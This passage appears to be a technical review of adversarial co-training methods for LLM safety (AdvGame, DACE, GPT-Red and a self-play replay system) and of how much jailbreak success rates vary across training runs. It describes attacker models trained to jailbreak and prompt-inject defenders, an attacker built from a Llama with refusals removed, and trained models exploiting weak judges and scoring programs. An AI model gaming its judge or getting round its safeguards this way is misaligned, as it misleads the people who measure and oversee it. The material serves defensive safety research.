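Zero-sum rewards like Self-RedTeam's can reward an attacker for making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful seed or deflects a harmless one, and rewards the defender for doing the opposite. Gibberish is neither compliance nor a good deflection, so it brings the attacker little reward on either kind of seed. A faithfulness check also ensures that an attack that changes the seed's meaning always ranks below one that preserves it.

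To deflect, the defender should offer safe information on a related subject rather than simply refuse. The judge is instructed to give a flat refusal only 3 to 5 points out of 10, which discourages the defender from refusing everything.

Paulus and colleagues use separate attacker and defender models, arguing that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. The experimental evidence is mixed. In the ablations by Wang and colleagues, sharing one model between the roles gave lower attack success rates than using two. Using a separate attacker also requires a model that will write attacks. The ordinary safety-trained Llama refused, so Paulus and colleagues used a version with its refusals removed.

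### Comparisons and averaged weights

For each seed, the attacker writes two attacks and the defender gives two responses to each. A judge model compares the two responses to each attack and picks the better one. It then compares the two attacks using those better responses, so that the attacker trains against a slightly stronger defender than the current one. Each winner and loser then form a pair for DPO training.

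Paulus and colleagues expected comparisons to be more reliable than scores because a judge that scores responses inconsistently may still pick the better of two. Comparisons should also help when every attack fails and GRPO would otherwise have no signal, because a pairwise judge can still pick the attack that came closer to working. If both responses are equally good refusals, however, the choice may be mostly noise.

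The attacks and responses come from averaged versions of the two models, not from the latest weights. After each update, the system blends the new weights into a running average. The paper calls 0.95 the decay rate, which normally means keeping 95% of the old average and adding 5% of the new weights. A lasting change in the model then takes about 14 updates to reach half strength in the average. (The paper's formula has these shares the other way round, which would leave almost no averaging.)

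Averaging would make the xy game less stable. If each player responds to a running average of its opponent, the distance grows by about 2.9% per step instead of 0.5%, because each player reacts to where the other used to be. With the penalty of strength 1, the players still converge, but the distance shrinks by only about 2% per step instead of 9%. Any benefit from averaging in AdvGame must come from something the toy game leaves out, such as noise in individual updates.

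### What happened when they removed each part

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns are ASRs on stored adversarial prompts. Arena-Hard tests conversational quality, and higher scores are better. Each of the three modified versions changes one part of the DPO version.

| Version | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.6% | 31.6% | 36.3% | 55.5 |
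| AdvGame with DPO | 8.5% | 4.7% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 16.6% | 5.1% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores one response at a time | 30.8% | 14.1% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| No averaged weights | 49.5% | 19.9% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 22.3% | 14.9% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

Removing the averages worsened results the most. The finished models in AdvGame are also averages, though, so part of this difference may come from testing smoother weights rather than from steadier training. Training the attacker mattered least, and on HarmBench it made almost no difference. The "fixed" attacker learned the required output format but got no better at breaking the defender. These tests all use stored prompts, so they may understate the value of a trained attacker against adaptive attacks.

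The attacker and defender both earned higher rewards when the judge scored one response at a time, but the defender was less safe and less useful in the tests. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one also raised the rewards, and Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models were exploiting the weaker judge. Rising rewards are therefore poor evidence of progress unless a different judge confirms it.

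The GRPO version fluctuated widely in training, but Paulus and colleagues warn that a better search for settings or a better reward design might fix this. Their results on Llama-3.1-8B support the warning. The GRPO version had an attack success rate of 1.5% on WildJailbreak, compared with 6.4% for the DPO version, and it also did better against PAIR, TAP and GCG. But it was much less useful, answering 45.6% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, compared with 69.9% for the DPO version and 98.8% for the original model.

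Averaging had the opposite effect with GRPO. When Paulus and colleagues used averaged models to generate the training text for GRPO on Qwen, the ASR rose from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak and from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench, where it ended slightly above the original model's. Unlike DPO, GRPO seems to need text generated by the current model, so averaging weights does not work in every co-training system.

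Paulus and colleagues also compared AdvGame on Llama with released models trained by circuit breakers and targeted LAT, neither of which trains an attacker. On WildJailbreak, the ASRs were close, at 6.4% for AdvGame, 6.9% for circuit breakers and 5.8% for LAT. On DAN, AdvGame was far worse, at 42.0% compared with 1.0% and 0.0%. Co-training therefore gave no clear safety advantage over the other two methods on stored prompts. AdvGame was more useful, scoring 41.0 on Arena-Hard compared with 22.1 and 20.7, but part of that gap may come from the starting models, since AdvGame used Llama 3.1 and the other two methods used Llama 3.

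### Replaying past failures

A penalty limits how far each player moves, but it does not keep old attacks in the defender's training. The self-play system that Wang and colleagues published in January 2026 therefore has a memory with two pools. One stores harmful goals for which the attacker failed to write a working attack, and the other stores attacks that the defender failed to resist. Each training batch mixes new examples with old ones from the pools.

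The system picks the examples with the highest priority, which is

(1 − r_i) + c · √(ln N / (n_i + 1))

where r_i is the reward the model last earned on example i, n_i is the number of times the system has replayed it, and N is the number of examples in the pool. The first term favours examples on which the model does badly, and the second favours those it has seldom revisited. The constant c sets the balance. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 examples and c is 0.5. An attack with a reward of 0.25 and eight replays gets a priority of 1.19, while an attack with a reward of 0.5 and no replays gets 1.81. The system replays the second first, even though the defender did better on it last time.

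After each replay, the new reward replaces the old one, and the example leaves the pool if the new reward reaches a threshold. This can remove examples too early. If an attack still works 30% of the time and a single refusal meets the threshold, the first replay has a 70% chance of removing that attack.

Wang and colleagues tested the priority rule separately from replay. On Qwen2.5-7B, replay alone produced less than a third of the drop in GCG's ASR that replay and the rule produced together. On Mistral, the ASR was 9.5% without replay, 8.3% with replay alone, and 8.5% with both, and the rule did not help against PAIR or TAP either. Replay was therefore useful on both models, but the priority rule helped only on Qwen2.5-7B.

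The system trains only on harmful goals, so over-refusal is a risk. The trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of safe prompts on OR-Bench, less than with any of the four other defences tested. The comparison does not include the undefended model. The trained model's MMLU score fell from 79.5 to 72.6, whereas AdvGame left the Qwen model's score unchanged on the version of MMLU it used.

### DACE's reward for neglected strategies

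Yu and colleagues designed DACE to address both the attacker's narrowing and the defender's forgetting. They first fine-tune the attacker to name a category of harm and a style of attack before writing each prompt, which places the prompt in one of 120 cells in a grid of harm categories and attack styles. The two models then take turns training with GRPO, and the attacker earns a bonus for filling cells that hold few successful attacks.

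The bonus depends on H, the entropy of the stored attacks over the grid. For a new attack, it is

max(0, increase in H from adding this attack / largest increase possible from adding one attack)

Suppose the grid has three cells holding 6, 3 and 1 attacks. Adding an attack to the third cell raises the entropy by 0.097, the largest possible increase, and earns a bonus of 1. Adding one to the second cell raises it by 0.019 and earns 0.19. Adding one to the first cell lowers the entropy and earns nothing. If the cells held 60, 30 and 10 attacks instead, the largest possible increase would be only 0.013, but the bonuses would still be 1, 0.22 and 0. Without dividing by the largest possible increase, the bonuses would shrink as the store grew.

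Rephrasing an attack earns no bonus, because the bonus depends only on the cell. The attacker could in principle name a rare strategy and then write its usual attack. Yu and colleagues rely on the initial fine-tuning to prevent this and check for it in a later audit.

DACE halves the bonus for failed attacks, but this may not prevent the kind of collapse that Padmakumar and colleagues saw when they rewarded variety. When every attack in a GRPO group fails in the same way, the factor of one half cancels out, just as the weight λ does in a simpler diversity bonus. Since only successful attacks enter the store, a cell where nothing works would stay empty and its bonus would remain at full value. DACE seems to have avoided this problem, because its final store had successful attacks in all 120 cells.

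### A pool that tracks uncertainty

DACE's replay pool is more cautious than Wang and colleagues' about discarding an attack. For each stored attack it keeps two counts, s for replays in which the attack succeeded and f for replays in which it failed. The estimated threat is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

which is the average of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. A new attack enters with one success, so its estimate is 2/3. One refusal lowers the estimate to 2/4, or 0.5, which is still above the pruning threshold of 0.45. A second refusal lowers it to 2/5, or 0.4. The system also requires more than two recorded results before it removes an attack, and there are now three, so the attack leaves the pool.

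At the start of each round, the system multiplies both counts by 0.9. Old results gradually lose influence, and the estimate becomes less certain, as it should when the defender has changed since the last test. Even with this decay, if the defender refuses an attack once in each of the next two rounds, the attack leaves the pool after the second refusal.

The system chooses attacks for replay by Thompson sampling, which draws one random number from each attack's distribution and picks the attacks with the highest draws. Suppose one attack has one success and no failures, and another has eight successes and four failures. Their estimated success rates are similar, at 0.67 and 0.64, but the standard deviations are 0.24 and 0.12. The less-tested attack gets very high draws more often, so the system tends to check it sooner.

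The defender answers each replayed attack several times, and the system records a success if any answer is unsafe. The estimate therefore measures the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in several attempts. With eight answers, an attack that works 10% of the time would count as a success in 57% of replays. Attacks that work only occasionally therefore stay in the pool, which is useful because a real attacker can try more than once.

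### How well DACE works

Yu and colleagues ablated each mechanism in turn. Without the bonus, attacks covered only 34.7% of the grid, but the defender remained about as resistant to old attacks. Without replay, coverage stayed at 99.1%, but early attacks from the store succeeded 3.4 times as often as in the full system. The replay result is more direct evidence of forgetting than Wang and colleagues' comparison, because Yu and colleagues tested the defender on the old attacks themselves. However, the ratio doesn't show how serious the forgetting was, since an increase from 1% to 3.4% would also be a factor of 3.4.

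The next table gives ASRs on HarmBench for Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o as the judge. AutoDAN-Turbo is an attacker that builds a library of strategies.

| Attack | Original | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 25.6% | 13.4% | 12.2% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% | 17.8% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 24.4% | 22.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 54.7% | 42.8% |

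DACE beat MAGIC on every attack, though some of the margins were small. The advantage was larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time against DACE and 20.9% against MAGIC. Multi-turn attacks remained a problem. X-Teaming succeeded against the Qwen model 79.1% of the time, compared with 94.9% before training.

The results also depend heavily on the judge. The trained Qwen model complied with 0.9% of plain HarmBench requests when judged by Qwen3Guard, which also supplied DACE's training rewards, and 12.2% when judged by GPT-4o. For the original model, the two judges gave almost the same figure (25.0% and 25.6%). Training may have taught the model to produce harmful answers that Qwen3Guard misses. A difference between the two test procedures could also explain the gap, since Self-RedTeam, which trained with a different judge, shows a similar one (4.7% and 19.4%). Yu and colleagues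 report that DACE keeps its advantage over MAGIC under other judges.

DACE achieved its low ASRs without making the models refuse harmless prompts much more often. After training, Qwen answered 99.4% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak and 94.0% of those in XSTest, almost exactly the same as before. Llama's XSTest figure fell slightly, from 90.8% to 89.4%.

### GPT-Red: many defenders and a real production model

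Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI applied co-training on a far larger scale in *GPT-Red* (July 2026). They built the attacker, also called GPT-Red, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model and trained it mainly to find prompt injections. Each training round starts with an ordinary task for an AI agent, such as searching the web or editing code. The attacker gets a goal, such as leaking private data, and one place where it may insert text, such as a single search result.

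The attacker can test drafts on the defender and use the results to revise them before submitting a final version. The defender then continues its task from the point where the attack appears. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one if it resists the attack and completes the original task, so it can't win by simply stopping work.

Programs and language models check every attack for validity, and an invalid attack gets a reward of zero. Without these checks, the attacker could succeed by changing things that a real adversary could not control, such as the format of a tool. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new.

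Wallace and colleagues inspected the checks and describe them as highly effective, but some attacks still exploited the automatic scoring. In one example, the defender's instructions ban emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counts the Chinese characters as a violation. Counting this as a successful attack teaches the attacker to exploit the scoring program and the defender to avoid a harmless reply.

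In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a few strategies. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different types of attack. Suppose one attack always beats the first of three defenders but never the other two. An attacker that relies on it gets an average reward of 1/3, while an attacker that finds a successful attack for each defender gets 1. Against the first defender alone, both would get 1, so the reward would not favor learning other attacks.

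To check whether the attacker adapted to its opponents, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks found for one defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had adapted. But training against a population of defenders rewards variety only between opponents, so an attacker could still use the same strategy every time it meets a particular defender. Their evidence for variety within a single task comes from reading the attacks rather than measuring it.

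### Is GPT-Red's training "healthy and stable"?

Wallace and colleagues call their self-play training "healthy and stable". Their evidence comes from smaller controlled experiments in which an attacker tries to make a GPT-5-series model break its system or developer instructions. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. If instability is defined as oscillation in the training curve, this training is unstable, but OpenAI interprets each dip as progress by the defender.

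Other measurements support that interpretation. The defender's robustness on separate tests rose almost steadily during training. Later versions of the attacker were also generally better than earlier ones at breaking defenders from every stage, which would be unexpected if the attacker and defender were cycling through the same strategies. However, the attack-success curve comes from one large run against one defender, so another run might behave differently.

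Wallace and colleagues also trained defenders against two attackers whose weights did not change. One wrote each attack in a single attempt, while the other could query the defender and refine its drafts. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust. This result supports training the attacker more strongly than AdvGame's comparison does, because one of the fixed attackers could still adapt its prompts to the defender. The attacker also needs a changing opponent. When only the attacker learned, it did well against the defender it trained on but worse against others, and it was more likely to settle into a narrow set of strategies.

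OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks along with a wide range of other tasks. It divided the attacks by how often they succeeded, trained on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each reserved set, and 89% in one. In a separate prompt-injection test, where GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and adapt to it, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. OpenAI found no genuine successes in a set of attacks written by people.

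OpenAI produced all of these results itself, and they do not isolate the effect of GPT-Red. They compare GPT-5.6 with earlier GPT models, which differ from it in many other ways, and models since GPT-5.2 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. GPT-Red supplied attacks for both training and testing. An attacker trained from scratch against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test, as would an attacker run by an outside group. The paper also contains little about GPT-5.6's resistance to jailbreaks, for which GPT-Red had less training.

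GPT-Red trained alongside its own defenders, and OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training data for GPT-5.6. This separation limited the risk from instability, because if co-training had collapsed, OpenAI could have discarded the attacker without having to repair the production model.

### What the remedies cost

The four systems add different amounts of work to ordinary safety training:

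| System | Models that learn | Judge | Main extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGame | One attacker and one defender | A language model with 32 or 70 billion parameters | Keeping averaged and reference copies of both |
| Wang and colleagues' self-play | One model in both roles | A language model that scores from 1 to 5 | Replaying and rescoring old failures |
| DACE | One attacker and one defender | Qwen3Guard | Fine-tuning the attacker first, and replaying old attacks |
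| GPT-Red | One attacker and many defenders | Programs and language models | Building the tasks, and querying defenders before each submission |

AdvGame ran on 16 high-end data-centre GPUs (H200s) for up to 48 hours, or 768 GPU-hours. Half the GPUs generated text and half updated the models. When both attacks on a seed are faithful, the judge makes five decisions: two on faithfulness, two between responses and one between attacks. With 32 seeds per batch, a run of 1,000 steps needs up to 160,000 judge decisions and 128,000 defender responses. Akhondzadeh and colleagues evaluated more than 128,000 attack attempts in a single training iteration, but AdvGame also has to train the attacker that writes its prompts.

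Replay needs little storage, because the pools hold only text and a few numbers, but answering the old attacks again takes computation. In DACE, the defender generates a full group of answers to each replayed attack, and the judge scores them all. If half of a batch came from the pool, the defender's part of training would take roughly twice as much computation as with the new attacks alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method also takes more computation than ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

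Wallace and colleagues estimate that GPT-Red took roughly as much computation as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of recent GPT-5 models, and they call it the largest safety training run ever documented. They do not give a figure in GPU-hours. Much of the computation produces no training examples, because the system discards every trial run against the defender except the last. If the attacker tests ten drafts before submitting, the defender runs eleven times to produce one example. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to test finished models, so the computation serves more than one purpose.

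A developer with limited compute should probably cut back on the attacker before the other parts. In AdvGame's ablations, averaging the weights took extra memory but no extra text generation, and removing it raised the WildJailbreak ASR by 41 percentage points. Keeping the attacker fixed raised the ASR by 8 points and would avoid having to update an entire model.

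## 2025–2026: how much safety training varies from run to run

Holding AdvGame's attacker fixed raised one attack success rate by 8 points. A difference of that size is evidence about the attacker only if repeated runs of the same recipe differ by much less. Runs also vary for reasons unrelated to an attacker, so the question is how much the attacker adds to that variation.

Chance affects a measured ASR at several stages. Another pretraining run on the same data would have produced a different base model. Safety training goes through its examples in a random order. Adversarial training adds only one source of its own, an attack search that may start from a random perturbation or sample its prompts from an attacker model. Developers usually test the finished model on sampled responses, which are labeled by a judge that is sometimes wrong.

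The variances of independent sources of variation add. Suppose the standard deviation from run to run is 4 points for ordinary safety training and 5 points for adversarial training. The adversary then contributes a standard deviation of √(5² − 4²) = 3 points, not 1. Calculating this requires knowing how much training varies without an adversary.

### Ordinary fine-tuning: 0.73 or 0.82

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety varies between runs when a model is fine-tuned on harmless data, a process that tends to weaken its safety training. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing any safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the seed, and saved the model after each of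 five epochs. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

Llama's score after four epochs on Dolly ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, the widest gap among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch. Five runs that span 9 points typically have a standard deviation of about 4 points. The usual spread was smaller.

Part of the gap comes from sampling the responses. At a score of about 0.78 on 440 requests, sampling can contribute a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points. Fraser and colleagues also tested a single model five times and found that its score varied enough to affect a researcher's conclusions. The fine-tuned models' scores varied more between tests than those of the original models.

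Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful with every seed, so the main finding held. The seed mattered more for smaller effects. On average, the Llama models were more harmful at a sampling temperature of 0.7 than at zero, where a model always picks the most likely token. But the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run at each temperature could have concluded the opposite.

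### The same safety training on 75 pretraining runs

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied safety training in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from a public collection of one-billion-parameter models, with three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes (a recipe is a source of text plus a way of filtering it). They gave each of these 75 base models the same instruction and safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models. They then sampled 20 responses from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse. A model's failure rates on all the prompts make up its vulnerability profile.

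They compared models by correlating their profiles, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety-training seeds had an average correlation of 0.984. With different pretraining seeds and the same data recipe, the correlation was 0.811. Changing the data recipe as well lowered it only to 0.779. Which jailbreaks worked therefore depended heavily on the pretraining run and hardly at all on the order of the safety examples.

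Correlation doesn't measure differences in overall level, so two models' profiles would correlate perfectly even if one complied 5 percentage points more often on every prompt. Chang and colleagues therefore analysed the average compliance rate separately. The safety-training seed mattered more for this average than for the profiles, explaining 19% of the variance between models (95% interval 11–37%), compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 49% for the data recipe.

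They also report that a single model's average rate typically lies 3.44 points from the average for its data recipe. If the variance splits 32 to 19 here too, the pretraining run accounts for about 2.7 points and the safety-training seed for about 2.1. This estimate is rough because they corrected for judge errors when calculating the split but not when calculating the 3.44 points. When two recipes are compared using one model each, 23.4% of comparisons put them in the wrong order, judging by each recipe's six-model average.

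The most effective attack also varied from run to run. Among 91 jailbreak templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs with different safety-training seeds, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds. Each template had 5 to 24 prompts, so some of this variation is noise. Even so, developers who reuse attacks found on an earlier model can expect some of them to work poorly on the new one.

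Fixing the seed is not enough to reproduce a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order. The average pairwise correlation among the three models was 0.844, barely above the 0.814 for different seeds on that recipe. They attribute the differences to GPU calculations, which are not perfectly repeatable.

A weak point in the study is its judge, WildGuard. Its estimate of the average non-refusal rate was 52.8%, which fell to 27.8% after a check against human labels. Human labels on four of the models still showed that profiles were more similar within a pretraining run than between runs. The largest models had one billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

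Neither study used adversarial training. Fraser and colleagues trained on harmless data. Chang and colleagues included jailbreak prompts in their safety data but did not search for new ones to use against the model during training. The two studies therefore provide baselines for run-to-run variation without adversarial training. Results varied by about 2 points with the order of safety examples, and by up to about 4 points with fine-tuning on harmless data.

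### DACE and MAGIC over three seeds

Yu and colleagues adversarially trained Qwen2.5-7B using three seeds each for DACE, their co-training method with a variety bonus and replay, and the older MAGIC. The table gives means and standard deviations. The first four rows are ASRs on stored adversarial prompts. The last column is the difference between the two means divided by the larger standard deviation.

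| Test | MAGIC | DACE | Difference in points | Difference ÷ larger SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 19.7 ± 1.6% | 6.9 ± 0.7% | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| DAN | 4.5 ± 0.4% | 0.5 ± 0.2% | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| HarmBench | 5.4 ± 0.7% | 2.5 ± 0.1% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 2.4 ± 0.8% | 0.1 ± 0.2% | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 33.2 ± 1.1% | 36.0 ± 0.7% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 94.2 ± 0.5% | 94.1 ± 0.2% | under 0.1 | 0.1 |

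In Yu and colleagues' figures, the main safety margins are about 3 to 10 times as large as the spread across seeds, not one to two orders of magnitude larger, as they say. The result is still clear on WildJailbreak, where a 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9.5 to 16 points, even with only three runs of each method. They rightly treat the difference on XSTest as noise.

These runs vary less than Chang and colleagues' models did, but rates near zero have less room to vary. If the spread is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the average rate, then 2.1 points at a rate of 53% corresponds to 1.7 points at MAGIC's 20% and 1.1 points at DACE's 7%. The observed spreads are 1.6 and 0.7 points. They show no sign of the large extra variation that adversarial training's reputation for instability would suggest. The comparison mixes different models, prompts and judges, though, so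 it cannot rule out that the adversary adds some variation.

Three runs are also too few to measure a spread well. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be from half to about six times the one observed. For DACE on WildJailbreak, that range is 0.4 to 4.4 points. The runs cover only one model, and one of the three MAGIC runs comes from the original MAGIC paper.

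Yu and colleagues mention a local rerun of MAGIC that came within 0.15 points of the published WildJailbreak ASR. The two local runs in their seed results differ from the published figure by 1.4 and 1.7 points, so this rerun seems to be a third one. They do not explain why it is missing from the average.

Some of DACE's other results look weaker given this spread. When Yu and colleagues added its parts to MAGIC one at a time, the WildJailbreak ASR fell by 2.0 points with replay, by another 2.8 with the grid of strategies and by another 8.2 with the variety bonus. They ran each version once. If each version's ASR has the same standard deviation as MAGIC's, 1.55 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the first two drops could easily be chance, but the third is probably real.

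Changing the judge had a larger effect than changing the seed. Qwen3Guard, which also supplied the training rewards, scored all the runs in the table. Yu and colleagues rescored one DACE run with two other judges and compared it with the scores that the MAGIC paper had published for the same judges:

| Judge | MAGIC, WildJailbreak | DACE, WildJailbreak | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 19.8% | 6.8% | 13.0 |
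| WildGuard | 46.7% | 25.7% | 21.0 |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 25.7% | 0.5 |

DACE is always ahead, but its lead ranges from half a point to 21 points depending on which judge scores the outputs. Repeating the training does not reduce this uncertainty, because the same judge still scores every repetition. The choice of judge during training mattered much less. A DACE run that used WildGuard for its rewards had an ASR of 7.4% when Qwen3Guard scored it, within the range of the three original seeds (6.2% to 7.6%).

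### Eight runs of LPA and LAT

Merzouk and colleagues report averages over eight runs for LPA, which trains on personality statements under latent perturbations, and for targeted LAT, their comparison method. Eight runs give a much more precise estimate of the standard deviation than three do, to between about 0.7 and 2 times the observed value. But the paper shows the standard deviations only as error bars and shaded bands, without numbers, and does not specify what differed between the runs. If only the order of the data changed, the results reflect fewer sources of variation than if the starting point of the latent search changed too.

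Merzouk and colleagues describe the 4% attack success rate of LPA without the refusal instruction as within the run-to-run variation of the full method. Individual runs of LPA may therefore differ by a few percentage points, even though the average rate is close to zero.

Some of the attacks on LPA have no error bar because the standard deviation was zero. This can happen when every run resists every attempt, which is a good result for safety but less informative about stability. Two models can both resist all of these attacks and still differ in how easily a stronger attack would break them.

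Stopping every LPA run at step 30, before usefulness fell, can also hide differences in how long each run stays useful. A run that begins to deteriorate at step 32 may look identical at step 30 to one that begins to deteriorate at step 60. The over-refusal results, the main evidence that LPA does less damage than LAT, have no reported spread.

### How many prompts, and how many runs

Two different calculations are relevant to whether a difference between methods is real. The first concerns the number of test prompts. If a model has an ASR of p on n independently chosen prompts, the standard error is

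√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of an ASR of 10% on 320 prompts is √(0.1 × 0.9/320), or about 1.7 points. In the GCG test on 320 HarmBench prompts, the ASR was 10.3% for DACE and 11.3% for MAGIC. The standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points, so the one-point gap is no evidence that DACE is better against GCG. A paired analysis could be more precise, because both models were tested on the same requests, but it needs the result for each request.

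Using four times as many prompts halves this error. It does nothing about the variation between training runs, because all the prompts go to the same trained model. The second calculation therefore concerns the number of runs. To detect a true difference of Δ between two methods whose results each vary with a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs per method is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

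The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If σ is 3 points, between the two baselines above, and Δ is 5 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 9/25 ≈ 5.6, so each method needs about six runs. The formula assumes σ is known, but a t-test estimates it from the same runs and so needs seven per method.

With the same σ, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 36 runs per method. Three runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 9 points. DACE's lead on WildJailbreak is larger than that, but many of the differences reported in this field are not. If a researcher trains two equally good methods once each, their ASRs will differ by more than 5 points about 24% of the time.

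Detecting rare failures takes even more runs. If one run in ten collapses, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all avoid it and a 43% chance that eight will. It takes 22 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one collapse. The repeated runs of DACE, MAGIC, LPA and LAT are therefore good evidence against frequent collapse on the models tested, but weak evidence against occasional collapse.

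### Separating the attacker from everything else

In the repeated adversarial runs, the differences between results combine the effects of everything that changed from one run to the next. A better design would use separate seeds for training and for the attack. The training seed would fix the order of the data and any random starting weights. The attack seed would fix the random choices in the search, such as the first perturbation or the prompts the attacker samples. Researchers would then train a model with every combination of training seed and attack seed, starting from the same base model each time.

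Suppose they use two of each and get these ASRs:

| | Attack seed A | Attack seed B |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed 1 | 6% | 12% |
| Training seed 2 | 7% | 13% |

Changing the training seed moves the attack success rate (ASR) by 1 point, and changing the attack seed moves it by 6, so most of the variation comes from the attack search. If the second row were 12% and 6% instead, both rows and both columns would average 9%, so neither seed would matter on average. But the ASR would still be twice as high for some combinations of seeds as for others. Runs that change one seed at a time, or both together, can miss this dependence on the combination.

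A real experiment would need more seeds than this, perhaps six of each. It would also need to repeat some seed combinations exactly, because Chang and colleagues' reruns show that identical seeds can still produce different models. Without those repeats, hardware noise would look like an interaction between the seeds.

The experiment also needs a comparison group that trains on a fixed set of attacks, with the same training seeds and no search. The difference between the two groups' variances estimates how much variance the search adds. In co-training, this includes variance from how the defender adapts, because a different early attack changes the defender, which changes every later attack.

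Both groups should use the same amount of computation, which can be matched in two ways. If both make the same number of defender updates, the group with a search uses more computation in total. If total computation is equal, the group without a search can update its defender more often, which could itself change how much the results vary. Running both comparisons would show whether the choice matters. DACE and MAGIC were not matched on computation, because replay gave DACE's defender 96 prompts per step instead of 64 and about 25% more responses to generate per round.

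Testing should add as little noise as possible. Evaluators should test each finished model on the same stored prompts and with several fresh attack searches, sample several responses to each prompt, and score them with at least one judge that was not used in training. The test attacks should use different seeds from those used in training.

Researchers should decide in advance what counts as a failed run, as Tava did, and include failed runs in the results. If nine runs end with an ASR of 5% and one collapses and ends at 60%, the average is 10.5% with a standard deviation of 17 points. Leaving out the failed run makes the method look stable, with an average of 5% and a standard deviation of zero.

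Almost no one could run GPT-Red thirty-six times, and even DACE needs a machine with eight A100s for each run. LPA would be a practical place to start, because a run takes minutes on one GPU. The models that Chang and colleagues used would also be suitable, because they are small and each data recipe has three pretraining runs. Researchers could therefore repeat the whole grid on a second and third base model to find out whether the adversary's share of the variation stays the same.
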